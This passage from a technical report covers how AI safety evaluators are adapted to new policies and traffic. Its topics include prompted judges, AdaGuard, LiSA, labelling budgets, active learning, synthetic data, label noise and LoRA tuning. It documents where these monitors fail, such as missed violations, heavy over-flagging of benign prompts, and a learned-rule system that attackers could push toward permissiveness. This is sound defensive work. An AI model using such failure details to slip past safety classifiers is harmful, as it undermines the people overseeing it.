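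They tested two changed versions of the policy. One made all mentions of self-harm safe and all sexual content unsafe. The other made any mention of a sensitive topic unsafe, even a neutral one. On the main dataset, the judges changed about 5% of their verdicts when they should have changed more than 15%. Removing the policy from the prompt changed accuracy by no more than about two points, which suggests that the judges were mostly applying a standard learned in training.

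The judges could follow an unfamiliar rule. When the policy declared only ball sports unsafe, most scored above 95% on texts about sports and other harmless subjects. But the Claude models and a small Cohere model got 15% to 45% of harmful prompts wrong under the same policy, presumably because they still flagged harmful prompts that it allowed.

Replacing the labels "safe" and "unsafe" with "1" and "2" more than doubled the number of verdicts that changed. Relabeling is easy and worth trying, but the changed verdicts aren't always correct. Balanced accuracy under the new policies rose in eight of ten comparisons, in one case from 57.5% to 68.1%, but in another it fell from 68.4% to 49.4%, which is no better than guessing.

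The evidence that judges adapt poorly to new policies is weaker outside the main set of prompts. On the main set, balanced accuracy fell from 67.2% under the original policy to 57.5% and 54.1% under the new ones. When the judges were also given the model's response, it fell only from 72.6% to about 69%, and on Sorry-Bench, a public benchmark, it rose by two points under one of the new policies. The prompt also told the judges not to explain their answers, so judges that reason through the policy first might follow it better.

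Adding facts to the prompt worked better than changing the rules. On the English prompts, which used slang and events from after July 2024, a short explanation of each unfamiliar term raised average F1 by 0.06. On the main dataset, explanations of regional terms gave no consistent benefit, probably because most judges had already learned them in training. Owners can therefore try adding a glossary when a prompted judge fails on new vocabulary.

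### Training on many policies

Training a model on many policies might help it follow them better. In *AdaGuard*, Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3Guard on 10,939 examples, each pairing a policy of 1 to 100 rules with a record of an AI agent's actions. Some examples had the same actions but different policies, so the model had to read the policy to judge each one correctly. Others varied the actions under the same policy. The fine-tuned model writes a short analysis and then lists the rules the agent broke.

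The researchers tested it on 1,000 held-out examples from their own dataset, AdaptiveSafety, and on 543 from DynaBench, a benchmark of user-written rules built by another team, which also trained the guard model DynaGuard. Every model received the policy. About half the examples in each test set are violations, so guessing would score about 50%.

| Model | Accuracy on AdaptiveSafety | Accuracy on DynaBench |
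|---|---|---|
| AdaGuard 8B | 89.5% | 76.8% |
| AdaGuard 0.6B | 82.6% | 51.4% |
| DynaGuard 8B | 64.1% | 80.1% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 58.9% | 51.9% |
| GPT-5.2, prompted | 76.1% | 83.1% |

AdaGuard and DynaGuard each do better on their own team's benchmark, much as Fomin's probes did better on datasets they had trained on. The smallest AdaGuard model is close to chance on DynaBench, so what it learned about reading policies apparently doesn't extend to different kinds of rules. The larger AdaGuard model keeps much of its accuracy on DynaBench, but GPT-5.2 does better without any special training.

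On AdaptiveSafety, the 8B model missed 18% of violations and wrongly flagged 3% of permitted interactions. GPT-5.2 missed 6% but wrongly flagged 42%. An owner who cares mostly about misses might prefer GPT-5.2 despite its lower accuracy. Feng and colleagues did not test the parts of their method separately, so it is unclear how much the paired examples contributed.

### Storing rules from reported errors

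Another approach adds to the model's prompt without changing the model. *LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich et al., 2026) describes a system that collects errors reported by users and has a language model turn them into general rules. When similar cases have different correct answers, the system also stores narrower rules for those cases. For each new item, it retrieves up to two rules of each kind and adds them to the judge's prompt.

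A bad general rule could cause many errors, so the system doesn't use one until enough cases support it. If $s$ cases support a rule and none contradict it, the system's confidence in the rule is

$$0.05^{1/(s+1)}$$

which is the lower 5% limit for the rule's accuracy, starting from no opinion about it. The default minimum is 0.55. Four supporting cases give 0.549 and five give 0.607, so a rule needs five.

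Kim and colleagues simulated 5 to 10 days of use on three benchmarks about privacy and harmful actions by agents, with 50 or 60 items a day. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as the judge, average F1 on separate test items rose from 0.818 to 0.962. When they randomly flipped 20% of the reported labels, F1 was still 0.917, compared with 0.854 when the system used general rules without waiting for enough support.

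In the simulation, users reported every error. Real users may complain when a filter blocks them but are less likely to report harmful text that it let through, and an attacker never will. A system that learns from these reports could learn mostly to permit more. The test items also came from the same benchmarks as the reported errors, so the results don't show that the rules help in a new domain. Both judges in the study were general language models that take instructions, and a trained head has no comparable way to use a written rule.

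### Whether these results conflict

The three studies mostly test different things. Alloula and colleagues asked judges to reverse rules about self-harm and sexual content, topics on which safety training gives models a strong bias. AdaGuard's policies often concern ordinary actions, such as sending a document, that are harmful only if a rule forbids them. LiSA's largest gains should also come in such cases, because a model has little bias toward one answer about an office's privacy rules. Alloula and colleagues also found that judges use added information more when they have less knowledge of the subject.

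The studies agree where they overlap. Qwen3Guard 8B, which was trained on a fixed list of harms, caught only 2% of the violations on DynaBench even though the policy was in its prompt. Nobody has tested AdaGuard or LiSA on reversed rules like those in the first study, so it is unknown whether either method can override a model's safety training.

To test their own evaluator, owners should collect items whose correct label differs between the old policy and the new one, run the evaluator with each policy in its prompt, and count how many verdicts change to the correct answer. They should also run items whose label stays the same, because a prompt that fixes 40 verdicts but breaks 60 others makes the evaluator worse. If few of the affected verdicts change, owners need a different judge, or relabelled examples and retraining.

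### Matching the repair to the test result

| Local test result | Likely cause | Repair to try first |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking intact, but recall or the false positive rate has changed | Scores have moved up or down | Set a new threshold on local items |
| Ranking intact, but scores don't match the observed share of unsafe items | Poor calibration | Fit temperature or Platt scaling on local labels, then reset the threshold |
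| Recall and false positive rate unchanged, but precision has changed | Different base rate | Add the change in log prior odds, then set the threshold by cost |
| A prompted judge fails on new terms | Missing knowledge | Explain the terms in the prompt |
| A prompted judge repeats errors that users report | Local rules missing from the prompt | Store rules drawn from the errors, and audit for unreported misses |
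| Agrees with old-policy labels but not new ones, and reads the policy | Policy change | Relabel the affected items, rewrite the policy and count the corrected verdicts |
| Agrees with old-policy labels but not new ones, and has a fixed head | Policy change | Relabel the affected examples, then retrain |
| No threshold is acceptable, although the labels are sound and the input is complete | The head doesn't separate the new texts | Retrain on local examples |

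## How many labelled examples re-tuning needs

When no threshold gives acceptable error rates, the owner has to retrain the head on newly labelled examples. Published figures for how many are needed range from 16 to more than a million, largely because they refer to different tasks. Building a metric from scratch means training the head to detect toxicity. Adapting a trained head should take fewer examples, because the training only has to correct it for new texts or a changed rule. Verifying the result takes further labelled examples that were not used in training. A claim that "300 examples" are enough may cover only one of these tasks.

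### The figures for Luna-2

Training a classifier from scratch usually takes a lot of data. According to Alderete and colleagues, developers fine-tuned widely used open guard models on about 10,000 to 87,000 examples.

Goel and colleagues give conflicting figures for how many labelled examples Luna-2 needs. They say it needs about 30,000 for personal information and about 100,000 for context adherence when describing the data, but that about 2,000 to 5,000 are enough for stable performance when describing the training procedure. They don't explain the difference or publish a learning curve, which would show accuracy after training on successively larger sets. The smaller figure may be a minimum and the larger one what they used. If so, Luna-2's published F1 scores come from the larger sets, and an owner can infer little from them about a head trained on 2,000 examples. Goel and colleagues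 also criticise an earlier evaluator, Luna, for typically needing about 100,000 examples, the same number they give for context adherence in Luna-2.

Neither figure is about re-tuning, and the claim about a "small in-house dataset" comes with no number. On its product page, the vendor, Galileo, tells customers to label 300 examples, which its software expands into 3,000 rows of training data for a new LoRA adapter, and promises a finished judge in "days, not quarters". This is a vendor's claim, and the page gives no learning curve or measurement of what the synthetic rows contribute. The 3,000 rows fall within Goel and colleagues' range of 2,000 to 5,000, but people labelled at most a tenth of them. The page also describes training a new judge, so it isn't evidence about adapting an old one.

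### Starting from nothing with few labels

The idea that a small dataset might be enough predates Luna-2. *Towards Agile Text Classifiers for Everyone* (Mozes, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2023) used prompt-tuning, which freezes a language model and trains only a few vectors placed in front of its input. It tested training sets of 10 to 2,000 examples on two Google models, T5 XXL with 11 billion parameters and PaLM with 62 billion. For comparison, the last row of this table shows BERT, an older encoder, trained on tens of thousands of examples.

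| Model and training examples | Offensive messages written to fool a classifier (F1) | Multi-turn conversations (F1) | Unhealthy comments, average of seven attributes (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM, 80 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| PaLM, 2,000 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| T5 XXL, 80 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.53 |
| T5 XXL, 2,000 | 0.91 | 0.48 | 0.75 |
| BERT, full training set | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.76 |

With 80 examples, PaLM already did better than BERT, though it improved a good deal more with another 1,920. T5 XXL learned almost nothing useful from 80. Luna-2's default backbone has 3 billion parameters, fewer than PaLM or T5 XXL, so PaLM's success is weak evidence that Luna-2 would succeed. T5 XXL's failure doesn't mean that Luna-2 would fail, because small models have improved since 2023 and Luna-2 uses LoRA rather than prompt-tuning.

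The figure of 80 also leaves out a lot of labelling. Half of those examples were positive, but fewer than 10% of the comments had any given attribute, so someone starting from unlabelled comments would have to label more than 400 random ones to find 40 positives. At a base rate of 2%, they would have to label about 2,000. Mozes and colleagues also used 500 validation examples to choose the best version of each dialogue and comment classifier.

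In *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*, Krause and Chang (2025) replaced a huge set of crowdworker labels at Google Ads with a small set from experts. They fine-tuned two small Gemini models to detect unsafe ads and measured the models' agreement with experts using Cohen's kappa.

| Task | Model size | About 100,000 crowd labels | 250 to 450 expert labels | Agreement among experts |
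|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | 1.8 billion | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| Easier | 3.25 billion | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.81 |
| Harder | 1.8 billion | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.78 |
| Harder | 3.25 billion | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.78 |

The larger model improved considerably. The smaller one performed as well as before, even with less than half a percent of the labels. Krause and Chang kept adding labels until performance levelled off, but neither model agreed with the experts nearly as closely as the experts agreed with one another. The "10,000x" in the title refers to larger models in production, for which they show no data. These experiments cut the number of labels by a factor of roughly 220 to 400.

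The cause of the improvement is also unclear, because three things changed at once. Experts replaced crowdworkers, whose labels had matched the experts' with a kappa of only 0.59 on the easier task and 0.41 on the harder one. The share of positive examples rose from about 5% to 40%, and an algorithm chose which ads the experts saw. Krause and Chang didn't try 450 expert labels on randomly chosen ads, which would have shown how much the selection helped. The evaluation items came from the same pool of hard cases as the new training items, which may have favoured the new models. The harder task had only about 150 evaluation items, so a kappa of 0.38 has a margin of error of roughly 0.15.

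### Adapting a classifier that already works

Yang, Tran and colleagues (2025) tested adaptation more directly, although with images, in *Customize Multi-modal RAI Guardrails with Precedent-based predictions*. They used a benchmark with 11 policies on subjects such as violence, deception and spam. They trained models on ten policies with 160 images each, then adapted them to the eleventh with 16 images, and repeated this with each policy as the new one.

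After Yang and colleagues fine-tuned the guard model LlavaGuard with LoRA, it caught only 36% of violations of the new policy, with a precision of 78%. Their own method caught 65%, with a precision of 67%. It stores labelled images with the model's explanation of each decision, and retrieves the most similar case when it judges a new image. Its F1 was much higher than LlavaGuard's (0.659 against 0.492), but its accuracy was less than three points higher (74.5% against 71.8%). LlavaGuard flagged fewer images, so a lower threshold might have closed part of the gap. Even so, 16 examples were clearly too few to teach a model a new policy by ordinary fine-tuning. In a separate experiment with 16, 160 and 640 images per policy, Yang and colleagues' method kept improving up to 640 images, where it overtook GPT-4 and Claude 3.

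*Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026) reports a more encouraging result for a classifier that marks personal information in text. Fine-tuning it on 10% of the training data from SPY, a collection of medical consultations and legal questions, raised its F1 above 96%. This is similar to what Goel and colleagues claim for Luna-2, in that a fraction of the available labels was enough to adapt a finished evaluator to a new domain.

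There are reasons to be careful with the SPY result. SPY is synthetic, so its test texts probably resemble its training texts more closely than next month's traffic resembles this month's. Privacy Filter labels every token, so one labelled document provides much more training signal than a single "safe" or "unsafe" label would. Some of the gain may also come from learning which details are labelled as personal in SPY, because Privacy Filter has a fixed policy that only fine-tuning can change. Finally, 10% of a dataset could be fifty documents or five thousand, so the percentage alone doesn't show how many labelled examples re-tuning needs.

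The most careful learning curve comes from outside safety. Lucca (2026), in *Train After You Measure*, sorted one person's email with LoRA adapters on two small models already trained to answer multiple-choice questions. Lucca registered the predictions before training, and compared the adapters with a logistic regression on word and character frequencies that used the same labels. These are the accuracies for identifying the type of message, on 135 test emails:

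| Training labels | Logistic regression | 0.8-billion-parameter model with adapter | 4-billion-parameter model with adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 68.1% | 49.3% | not run |
| 100 | 70.4% | 67.4% | 69.6% |
| 200 | 74.1% | 70.4% | not run |
| 300 | 73.3% | 77.8% | not run |
| 400 | 75.2% | 78.5% | 77.8% |
| 587 | 73.3% | 74.1% | 76.7% |

Always choosing the most common type would score 58.5%, and the smaller model's adapter scored below that with 50 labels. It had made nearly all its gains by 300 labels. The later fall to 74.1% is a difference of about six emails, and the 95% interval for one of these accuracies is about 15 points wide, so the fall doesn't show that extra labels did harm. The test is also too small to tell whether the adapters beat logistic regression on this question.

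Lucca also tested three yes-or-no questions, such as whether a message needs a reply, which have the same form as most safety metrics. Logistic regression did better on average at every training size, and with all 587 labels it scored 93.1%, against 90.4% and 89.9% for the adapters. It took under a millisecond per question, compared with 306 and 1,681 milliseconds for the adapters. But it never recognised the two rarest message types, which had 7 and 8 training examples, while the adapters recognised one of them, spam, in some runs. Lucca suggests having at least 15 examples of every class before trying again. If 2% of traffic is unsafe, a random sample would need about 750 items to contain 15 unsafe ones.

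Results from one person's inbox can't establish how many labels a toxicity head needs, but together these studies suggest that a few hundred are a reasonable first attempt at adaptation and a few dozen are probably too few, at least for small models. They also suggest training a logistic regression on the same labels as an easy precaution. If the re-tuned head can't outperform it, the labels or the head need attention before anyone collects more labels.

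### Which items to label

Random sampling uses most of the labelling budget on items that the evaluator already classifies correctly. Active learning picks the items whose labels should improve the head most. MIT's *Growing or Compressing Datasets* gives a simple one-dimensional example in which the error after $n$ labels is proportional to $2^{-n}$ with active selection and to $1/n$ with random selection. If both errors start at the same level, cutting them to 1% of it takes about 7 chosen labels or 100 random ones. Active selection works like a binary search here, with each label ruling out half of the remaining possibilities. Safety labels won't give savings this large, because texts differ in far more than one dimension and a single wrong label can send the search in the wrong direction.

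The usual items to label are those near the threshold. After a change of domain, however, the items to label are those in the score range where safe and unsafe local items overlap. If every logit has fallen by 1.5, for example, the items around the old threshold are mostly unsafe, and the difficult cases have lower scores.

This method also can't find confident mistakes. If the evaluator gives a new kind of attack a score of 0.01, nobody will ever label it. Running a prompted judge on a sample of traffic and labelling the items where the two disagree catches some of these, and so do complaints from users. Another way is to group the texts by similarity and label a few from each group that has little or no training data. A random share catches mistakes that the evaluator and the judge both make. For a budget of 300 labels, an owner might start with this split and adjust it according to where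 the errors turn up:

| Source of items | What they help to correct | Items |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap between safe and unsafe scores | Errors close to the decision boundary | 90 |
| Disagreements with another judge or with users | Confident errors | 90 |
| Groups of texts missing from the training data | Errors on new topics, formats and languages | 60 |
| Random traffic | Errors that the other sources miss | 60 |

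Krause and Chang combined two of these ideas. A prompted model first labelled a large collection of ads, and their software then clustered the two classes separately. Where a cluster of ads labelled harmful overlapped with a cluster labelled harmless, the software picked the closest pairs with opposite labels and sent them to experts. If there were too many pairs, it favoured those that covered more of the data. Variety matters because labelling happens in batches, since retraining a large model after every label would take too long. A batch of the most uncertain items can easily consist of one template repeated thirty times.

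When unsafe items are very rare, known ones can be used to find others. In *Enhancing User Safety*, Kumar, Xi and colleagues at Google (2026) looked for ads that are offensive only beside a particular search, such as a revealing dress shown to someone shopping for a child. They linked ads with similar images and landing pages, and spread the label "offensive" from known cases to the ads linked to them. They then used the resulting ads to find borderline examples for training. This method efficiently finds ads similar to known cases but misses offensive ads that resemble no earlier one, which is another reason to keep the random share.

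Active selection distorts the base rate. If 40% of the chosen items are unsafe, compared with 2% of traffic, the re-tuned head will give scores that are too high. The base-rate correction would subtract about 3.5 from each logit, but it assumes that the chosen unsafe items are typical of all unsafe items, and active selection is designed to pick untypical ones. Resetting the threshold on a random local sample is safer. Because the chosen items are untypical, they also can't be used as a test set.

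### What synthetic examples add and copy

A language model can turn one labelled example into many by rephrasing it, changing the topic, or altering it just enough to reverse the label. For instance, Goel and colleagues inserted false statements into well-supported answers to create negative examples for context adherence. Generated examples help most when real unsafe examples are scarce, because the head then trains on more varied wording and more balanced classes.

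Expansion can't add information about local traffic that neither the seed examples nor the generator contains. If the 300 seeds include no attacks in Portuguese, the 3,000 rows probably won't either, unless someone asks the generator for them. Expansion also multiplies mistakes. If 15 of the 300 seeds are mislabelled and each seed produces ten rows, the training set will have 150 mislabelled rows in 15 consistent groups. A head can learn a consistent mistake much more easily than scattered errors, which tend to cancel out.

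The generator may also leave traces in the examples. If a language model wrote all the unsafe examples and people wrote the safe ones, the head can score well by recognising machine-written prose, much as Fomin's probes could exploit features of particular datasets. Inserted falsehoods may have a detectable style too. Generating both classes in the same way reduces this risk.

Using models to label the examples has a related weakness, because the models can make the same mistakes. Goel and colleagues take a majority vote among several large models when human labelling isn't feasible. If three models are each right 90% of the time, the majority is right 97.2% of the time when their mistakes are independent, but only 90% when their mistakes are identical. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that safety judges share many of their errors, so the true figure is probably between the two.

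Kumar and colleagues at Google fine-tuned a large "teacher" model on human labels, including several thousand for borderline examples, then had it label a vast number of real query–ad pairs to train a small, fast "student". This avoids artificial text, but the student still inherits the teacher's errors. In a live test, the student cut the number of offensive pairs shown by more than 80% compared with the previous system, at the same false positive rate. However, another Gemini model judged the outcome, and the student also had a new architecture, so the improvement can't be attributed entirely to the machine-made labels.

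An owner can measure how much expansion helps by training one head on the 300 real examples and another on the expanded set, then testing both on real items. As with near-copies in traffic, all rows from one seed must stay on the same side of any split.

### How label errors limit accuracy

More examples help only if their labels are mostly right. If a share $\rho$ of the labels are wrong at random, a standard approximation in learning theory says that the number of labels needed grows in proportion to

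$$\frac{1}{(1-2\rho)^2}$$

With 10% errors, an owner needs about 1.6 times as many labels, and with 20% about 2.8 times as many.

Random labelling errors do much more damage when unsafe items are rare. If 200 of 10,000 items are unsafe, and labellers recognise all 200 but also mark 2% of the safe items as unsafe, they produce 196 false "unsafe" labels. The labels are 98% accurate overall, but nearly half of the "unsafe" examples used to train the head are actually safe.

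When Kumar and colleagues trained their earlier ad classifier, repeating the rare offensive examples helped only slightly and often amplified the errors in their labels. Deeper models often became more confident in wrong predictions. The quality of the human labels still limited performance, so they regularly tested their raters on unambiguous examples and kept labels only from those who scored well. They also had experts review items labelled offensive that a preliminary model had confidently classified as harmless. Krause and Chang likewise report that their small expert sets reliably beat crowd labels only when the experts' kappa was above about 0.8.

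If labellers make few mistakes, labelling twice as many training items once can be better than having two people label each item. Suppose each labeller is wrong 10% of the time, independently, and a third person settles every disagreement correctly. By the approximation above, 600 items labelled once are about as useful as 384 perfect labels, while 300 items labelled twice are about as useful as 288. At an error rate of 20%, labelling twice is better, with the equivalent of 254 perfect labels against 216. This comparison holds only for random errors. If the two labellers read the definition differently, extra items won't average the difference away, and only items that both have labelled will reveal it. It makes sense to label the first hundred or so items twice, fix the written definition, and then decide whether to keep labelling twice.

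### What the labels cost in time

Two people who each spend two minutes on 300 items need 20 hours between them. Settling disputes comes on top of this. These are rough totals for a complete re-tuning, including a test of the size used in the earlier score-band example:

| Task | Assumptions | Person-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Label 300 training items | Two people, two minutes per item | 20 |
| Settle disputes | 30 items, both people, ten minutes per item | 10 |
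| Label 1,000 test items | Two people, two minutes per item | 67 |

Training takes much less time than labelling. Three passes over 3,000 rows of 1,250 tokens each would take roughly half an hour for a 3-billion-parameter model on a modern data-centre GPU, assuming about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. Training on only the 300 real examples would take about three minutes. Labelling is also likely to take more than two minutes per item for long conversations, or for metrics like context adherence, where the labeller has to read the source documents.

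Verification takes most of the time, which people tend to leave out when they claim that re-tuning is quick. The owner can reuse the test set for later versions of the head if the traffic and policy haven't changed, but has to build it before knowing whether the first version works.

Training is quick, so owners don't have to guess in advance how many labels they need. They can train on 100, 200 and 300 examples and compare the results on a separate validation sample. Labelling another hundred training examples would take almost seven hours, not counting time spent resolving disputes, so it's worth first checking that the last hundred improved the results by more than the validation sample's margin of error.

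## Training one head per metric and checking it before release

Re-tuning fits the adapter to the new labelled examples. In the LoRA formula

$$W + c\,BA$$

it changes only $A$ and $B$. It can start from their trained values, so the head begins with what it learned in its old domain.

The constant $c$ controls how strongly the adapter affects the layer. Alderete and colleagues set it to 16, while Goel and colleagues report settings that would make it 1 under the usual formula. Optimisers such as Adam take steps of about the same size however large the gradient is, so the same learning rate would change a layer roughly 16 times as fast when $c$ is 16 as when it is 1. Copying a learning rate from a paper is therefore safe only if the owner also copies $c$.

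The training goes in this order:

1. Freeze the backbone and check which weights the software will actually train.
2. Mix the new examples with some old ones.
3. Try several learning rates.
4. Repeat the best setting with several random seeds.
5. Choose a version using validation data.
6. Set the threshold on a random local sample, then run the final test on other items.

The threshold comes last because every round of training shifts the scores. Even experts benefit from the check in step 1. In one set of runs, Alderete and colleagues accidentally left most of a new classification head at its random starting values, noticed only afterwards, and had to retrain those models.

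### Mixing old examples with new ones

Training a model only on new examples can make it worse at what it could already do, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. A toxicity head re-tuned on 300 polite banking conversations might miss insults it used to catch.

The usual remedy is replay, which mixes old training data into the new. *MSSR* (2026) recommends replay for LoRA because it changes only the data, whereas other remedies require estimating which weights matter or storing an extra model.

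The old material doesn't have to be the original training set, which a vendor may not share. The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes a language model fine-tuned on new data mixed with some original data and some text that the unmodified model had generated. In a small experiment in *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026), a model with 2 million parameters learned four tasks in turn, such as addition and sorting, and self-generated replay eliminated the forgetting. In more realistic tests, the best results came from penalising any change in the model's predictions on old material. For an evaluator, a loss of this kind would be

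$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\text{CE}\bigl(y_i,\,p_{\text{new}}(x_i)\bigr) + \frac{\beta}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\text{KL}\bigl(p_{\text{old}}(x_j)\,\|\,p_{\text{new}}(x_j)\bigr)$$

The first term is the cross-entropy error on $n$ new labelled examples. The second term grows as the new head's scores move away from the old head's on $m$ old texts, and $\beta$ sets its weight. The old texts need no human labels, but the new head learns the old head's mistakes. After a policy change, the owner has to leave out or relabel any old texts that the new rule affects.

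It is unclear how much old data a head needs when it is retrained. *Domain-Adaptive Continued Pre-Training of Small Language Models* (2025) reports that 1–5% of the original data is enough, but that figure is for continued pretraining, where the new data is also huge. For a head first trained on 30,000 examples, 1–5% is 300 to 1,500 examples. If there were only 300 new examples, the old ones would make up between half and five sixths of the mixture, so the owner should try more than one ratio.

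Training on a small set also means repeating each example many times. Alderete and colleagues estimated from pilot runs that their models needed about 750 training steps of 16 examples, which would be 40 passes through a set of 300. Re-tuning should need fewer steps because the head is already trained. Still, *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) found that an adapter trained repeatedly on the same solutions to reasoning problems could break when fine-tuned again, while using a fresh solution on each pass prevented the damage. Nobody seems to have tested whether safety heads break in the same way. A simple precaution is to start each round of re-tuning from the original adapter and use all the local labels collected so far.

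### A controlled comparison of training choices

Alderete and colleagues (October 2026) provide the most careful evidence on how training choices affect a small safety classifier. They trained an encoder and a decoder (a model that reads from left to right and can generate text) to label prompts safe or unsafe. Each model had about 400 million parameters, and the two had the same pretraining data, tokenizer and number of layers. The researchers trained them on 29,095 human-labeled prompts from Aegis 2.0. They removed 219 test prompts that also appeared in the training data, 34 of which had a different label there, and tested on the remaining 1,709.

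They trained most versions with 15 random seeds and chose their main analyses in advance. Most of them work at Fiddler AI, which sells monitoring for AI systems and so has a commercial interest in the subject, but many of the results reflect poorly on small trained classifiers.

The comparison judge was Ministral 3 8B Instruct, a general model with 8 billion parameters that had a prompt but no training for the task. Besides Aegis, the tests used WildJailbreak (synthetic prompts, many of them adversarial), ToxicChat (real user prompts) and OR-Bench (benign prompts that look harmful). The first three results columns give balanced accuracy:

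| Model and output | Training | Aegis 2.0 | WildJailbreak | ToxicChat | Benign OR-Bench prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder, classification head | LoRA | 82.6% | 63.8% | 79.1% | 37.9% |
| Encoder, classification head | Full | 84.6% | 69.6% | 82.4% | 27.1% |
| Decoder, classification head | LoRA | 78.0% | 54.5% | 75.4% | 61.7% |
| Decoder, classification head | Full | 80.8% | 56.5% | 77.1% | 53.3% |
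| Decoder, verdict word | LoRA | 78.7% | 55.7% | 76.8% | 66.0% |
| Decoder, verdict word | Full | 81.3% | 57.7% | 77.8% | 45.7% |
| Decoder, verdict and reason | LoRA | 82.7% | 69.0% | 84.5% | 29.1% |
| Decoder, verdict and reason | Full | 82.6% | 68.7% | 86.3% | 34.2% |
| Prompted 8B, verdict word | None | 76.8% | 77.7% | 80.2% | 2.6% |
| Prompted 8B, verdict and reason | None | 77.1% | 73.2% | 78.3% | 2.0% |
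| Prompted 8B, scores for the two label words | None | 78.9% | 77.9% | 84.0% | 2.6% |

### Learning rate and random seeds

In the table, full fine-tuning beats LoRA on Aegis by two to three points whenever the model learned only the label. On the encoder, this lead came from the learning rates, which the researchers had taken from earlier work. They then tried six rates for each method, with five seeds per rate, and measured balanced accuracy on separate validation data:

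| Learning rate, relative to the original | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 86.3% | 85.9% |
| 1/4 | 86.9% | 86.8% |
| 1/2 | 86.2% | 86.8% |
| 1 | 83.6% | 86.6% |
| 2.5 | 80.5% | 84.8% |
| 5 | 68.0% | 83.2% |

LoRA is much more sensitive to a learning rate that is too high. The two methods had equivalent test scores when each used its best rate, so an owner who finds LoRA inaccurate should try a lower rate before giving up on LoRA.

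The random seed, which sets the starting values of the new weights and the order of the examples, mattered almost as much. At the original rate, the 15 LoRA encoders trained with identical data and settings scored from 77.7% to 84.6% on the test. At the better rate, the standard deviation between seeds fell from 2.0 points to about 0.7. Repeating a run is affordable, since all the experiments together cost $88.60 in rented GPU time.

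The researchers also show why choosing a rate requires separate validation data. In an earlier search, they compared five LoRA rates on the test set, and the best appeared to gain 1.3 points. Picking the best of five noisy results would have produced an apparent gain of about 1.0 point by chance. An owner's validation set will usually be smaller than the researchers' 1,099 items. With 200 items and an accuracy of 85%, the margin of error is about 5 points, so the owner could reject a very bad rate but could not choose between two good ones.

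### Training the head to give a reason

Training the LoRA decoder to write a one-sentence explanation after its verdict raised its balanced accuracy on Aegis from 78.7% to 82.7%. The explanation can't influence the verdict, because the model writes the verdict first. It helps only during training, when each example supplies about 37 tokens to learn from instead of two. In use, the system could stop after the verdict, so the gain need not slow it down. The 8B model wrote the training explanations after seeing each prompt and its human label.

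To find out where the gain came from, the researchers replaced the reasons:

| What followed the verdict in training | Balanced accuracy | Share of the gain kept |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 78.7% | None |
| The same fixed sentence every time | 78.2% | None |
| A reason written for a random prompt | 80.3% | 42% |
| A reason written for another prompt with the same label | 81.1% | 60% |
| The prompt's own reason | 82.7% | 100% |

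Extra length alone doesn't help, and a reason specific to the prompt helps most. It is less clear why reasons for unrelated prompts help at all. The model learns a fixed sentence within a few hundred steps and then gets no more training signal from it, while varied reasons keep providing one.

The 4.0-point gain may be too high, because the version without reasons was trained at a poor learning rate. At half that rate it scored 80.4%, which cuts the difference to 2.3 points. Nobody retrained the version with reasons at a lower rate, so the gain with both versions well tuned is unknown. With full fine-tuning, the gain was only 1.3 points, too small for the study to confirm. The method is still reasonable to try with an adapter, especially since it cut false alarms on OR-Bench from 66% to 29%.

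### Results with less training data

The researchers also tested each model partway through training. These are balanced accuracies on Aegis at the original learning rates:

| Model | 4,000 examples | 8,000 | 12,000 | 29,095 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder, LoRA | 79.6% | 80.8% | 80.5% | 82.6% |
| Encoder, full fine-tuning | 81.1% | 82.8% | 82.8% | 84.6% |
| Decoder with verdict word, LoRA | 75.6% | 76.1% | 76.8% | 78.7% |
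| Decoder with verdict and reason, LoRA | 77.8% | 80.3% | 80.4% | 82.7% |

Both models were close to 50% without training, so most of the improvement came from the first 4,000 examples. The next 25,000 added only three to five points. The early figures may understate the improvement possible from 4,000 examples, because the models had seen each one once and had taken only 250 training steps.

These results suggest that once an owner has a few thousand examples, a better learning rate or training target can help as much as several times more labels. They don't measure re-tuning, because the models started with no safety training. The smallest set is also more than ten times the size of a 300-example set.

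### Worse performance outside the training domain

On in-domain data, every trained model scored higher than the 8B model's generated verdict, and all but two scored higher than its best result of 78.9%. But the 8B model's score depends on the prompt's wording, and after allowing for this, only the fully fine-tuned encoder with a classification head had a lead large enough for the study to detect reliably.

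The trained models did much worse on unfamiliar prompts. They flagged 27% to 66% of OR-Bench's benign prompts as unsafe, while the 8B model flagged 2% to 3% and also caught 93% to 95% of the benchmark's openly toxic prompts. Every trained model scored below the 8B model on WildJailbreak, and the results on ToxicChat were mixed.

Changing the threshold wouldn't fix this. When the researchers set the thresholds of the models with classification heads so that each caught as many unsafe prompts as the 8B model, these models still flagged 30% to 87% of the benign OR-Bench prompts. Their ROC-AUC was also lower than the 8B model's, which means they were worse at ranking unsafe prompts above benign ones. One possible cause is that the training data repeated thousands of unsafe prompts.

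The comparison is uneven because the 8B model is about 20 times larger and may have seen these public datasets in pretraining. The trained models' results also come from the original learning rates, and a better-tuned adapter might do better. But an owner who tested only on Aegis would have seen the small models win, with no warning that they would block a large share of harmless requests.

### Separate heads or one joint head

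Luna-2's design makes it easy to re-tune one metric at a time, which is useful because metrics often fail separately. In Duan's tests of modified models, for example, probes for personal information lost accuracy far more often than probes for unsafe requests. Metrics also need different labels, since a polite attempt to override a chatbot's instructions is a prompt injection but isn't toxic. Finally, replacing one metric's adapter doesn't affect the others, but changing a joint adapter can alter every metric's scores, so all of them need retesting.

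The main objection is the time labelling takes. At 300 examples each, 20 metrics need 6,000 labels. If two people each spend two minutes on every label, that takes 400 person-hours, not counting test labels. This is close to the worst case, because a labeller can mark several metrics while reading a text once, and a metric that passes its local test needs no re-tuning. However, the most useful training items differ from metric to metric, which limits how much time shared reading saves.

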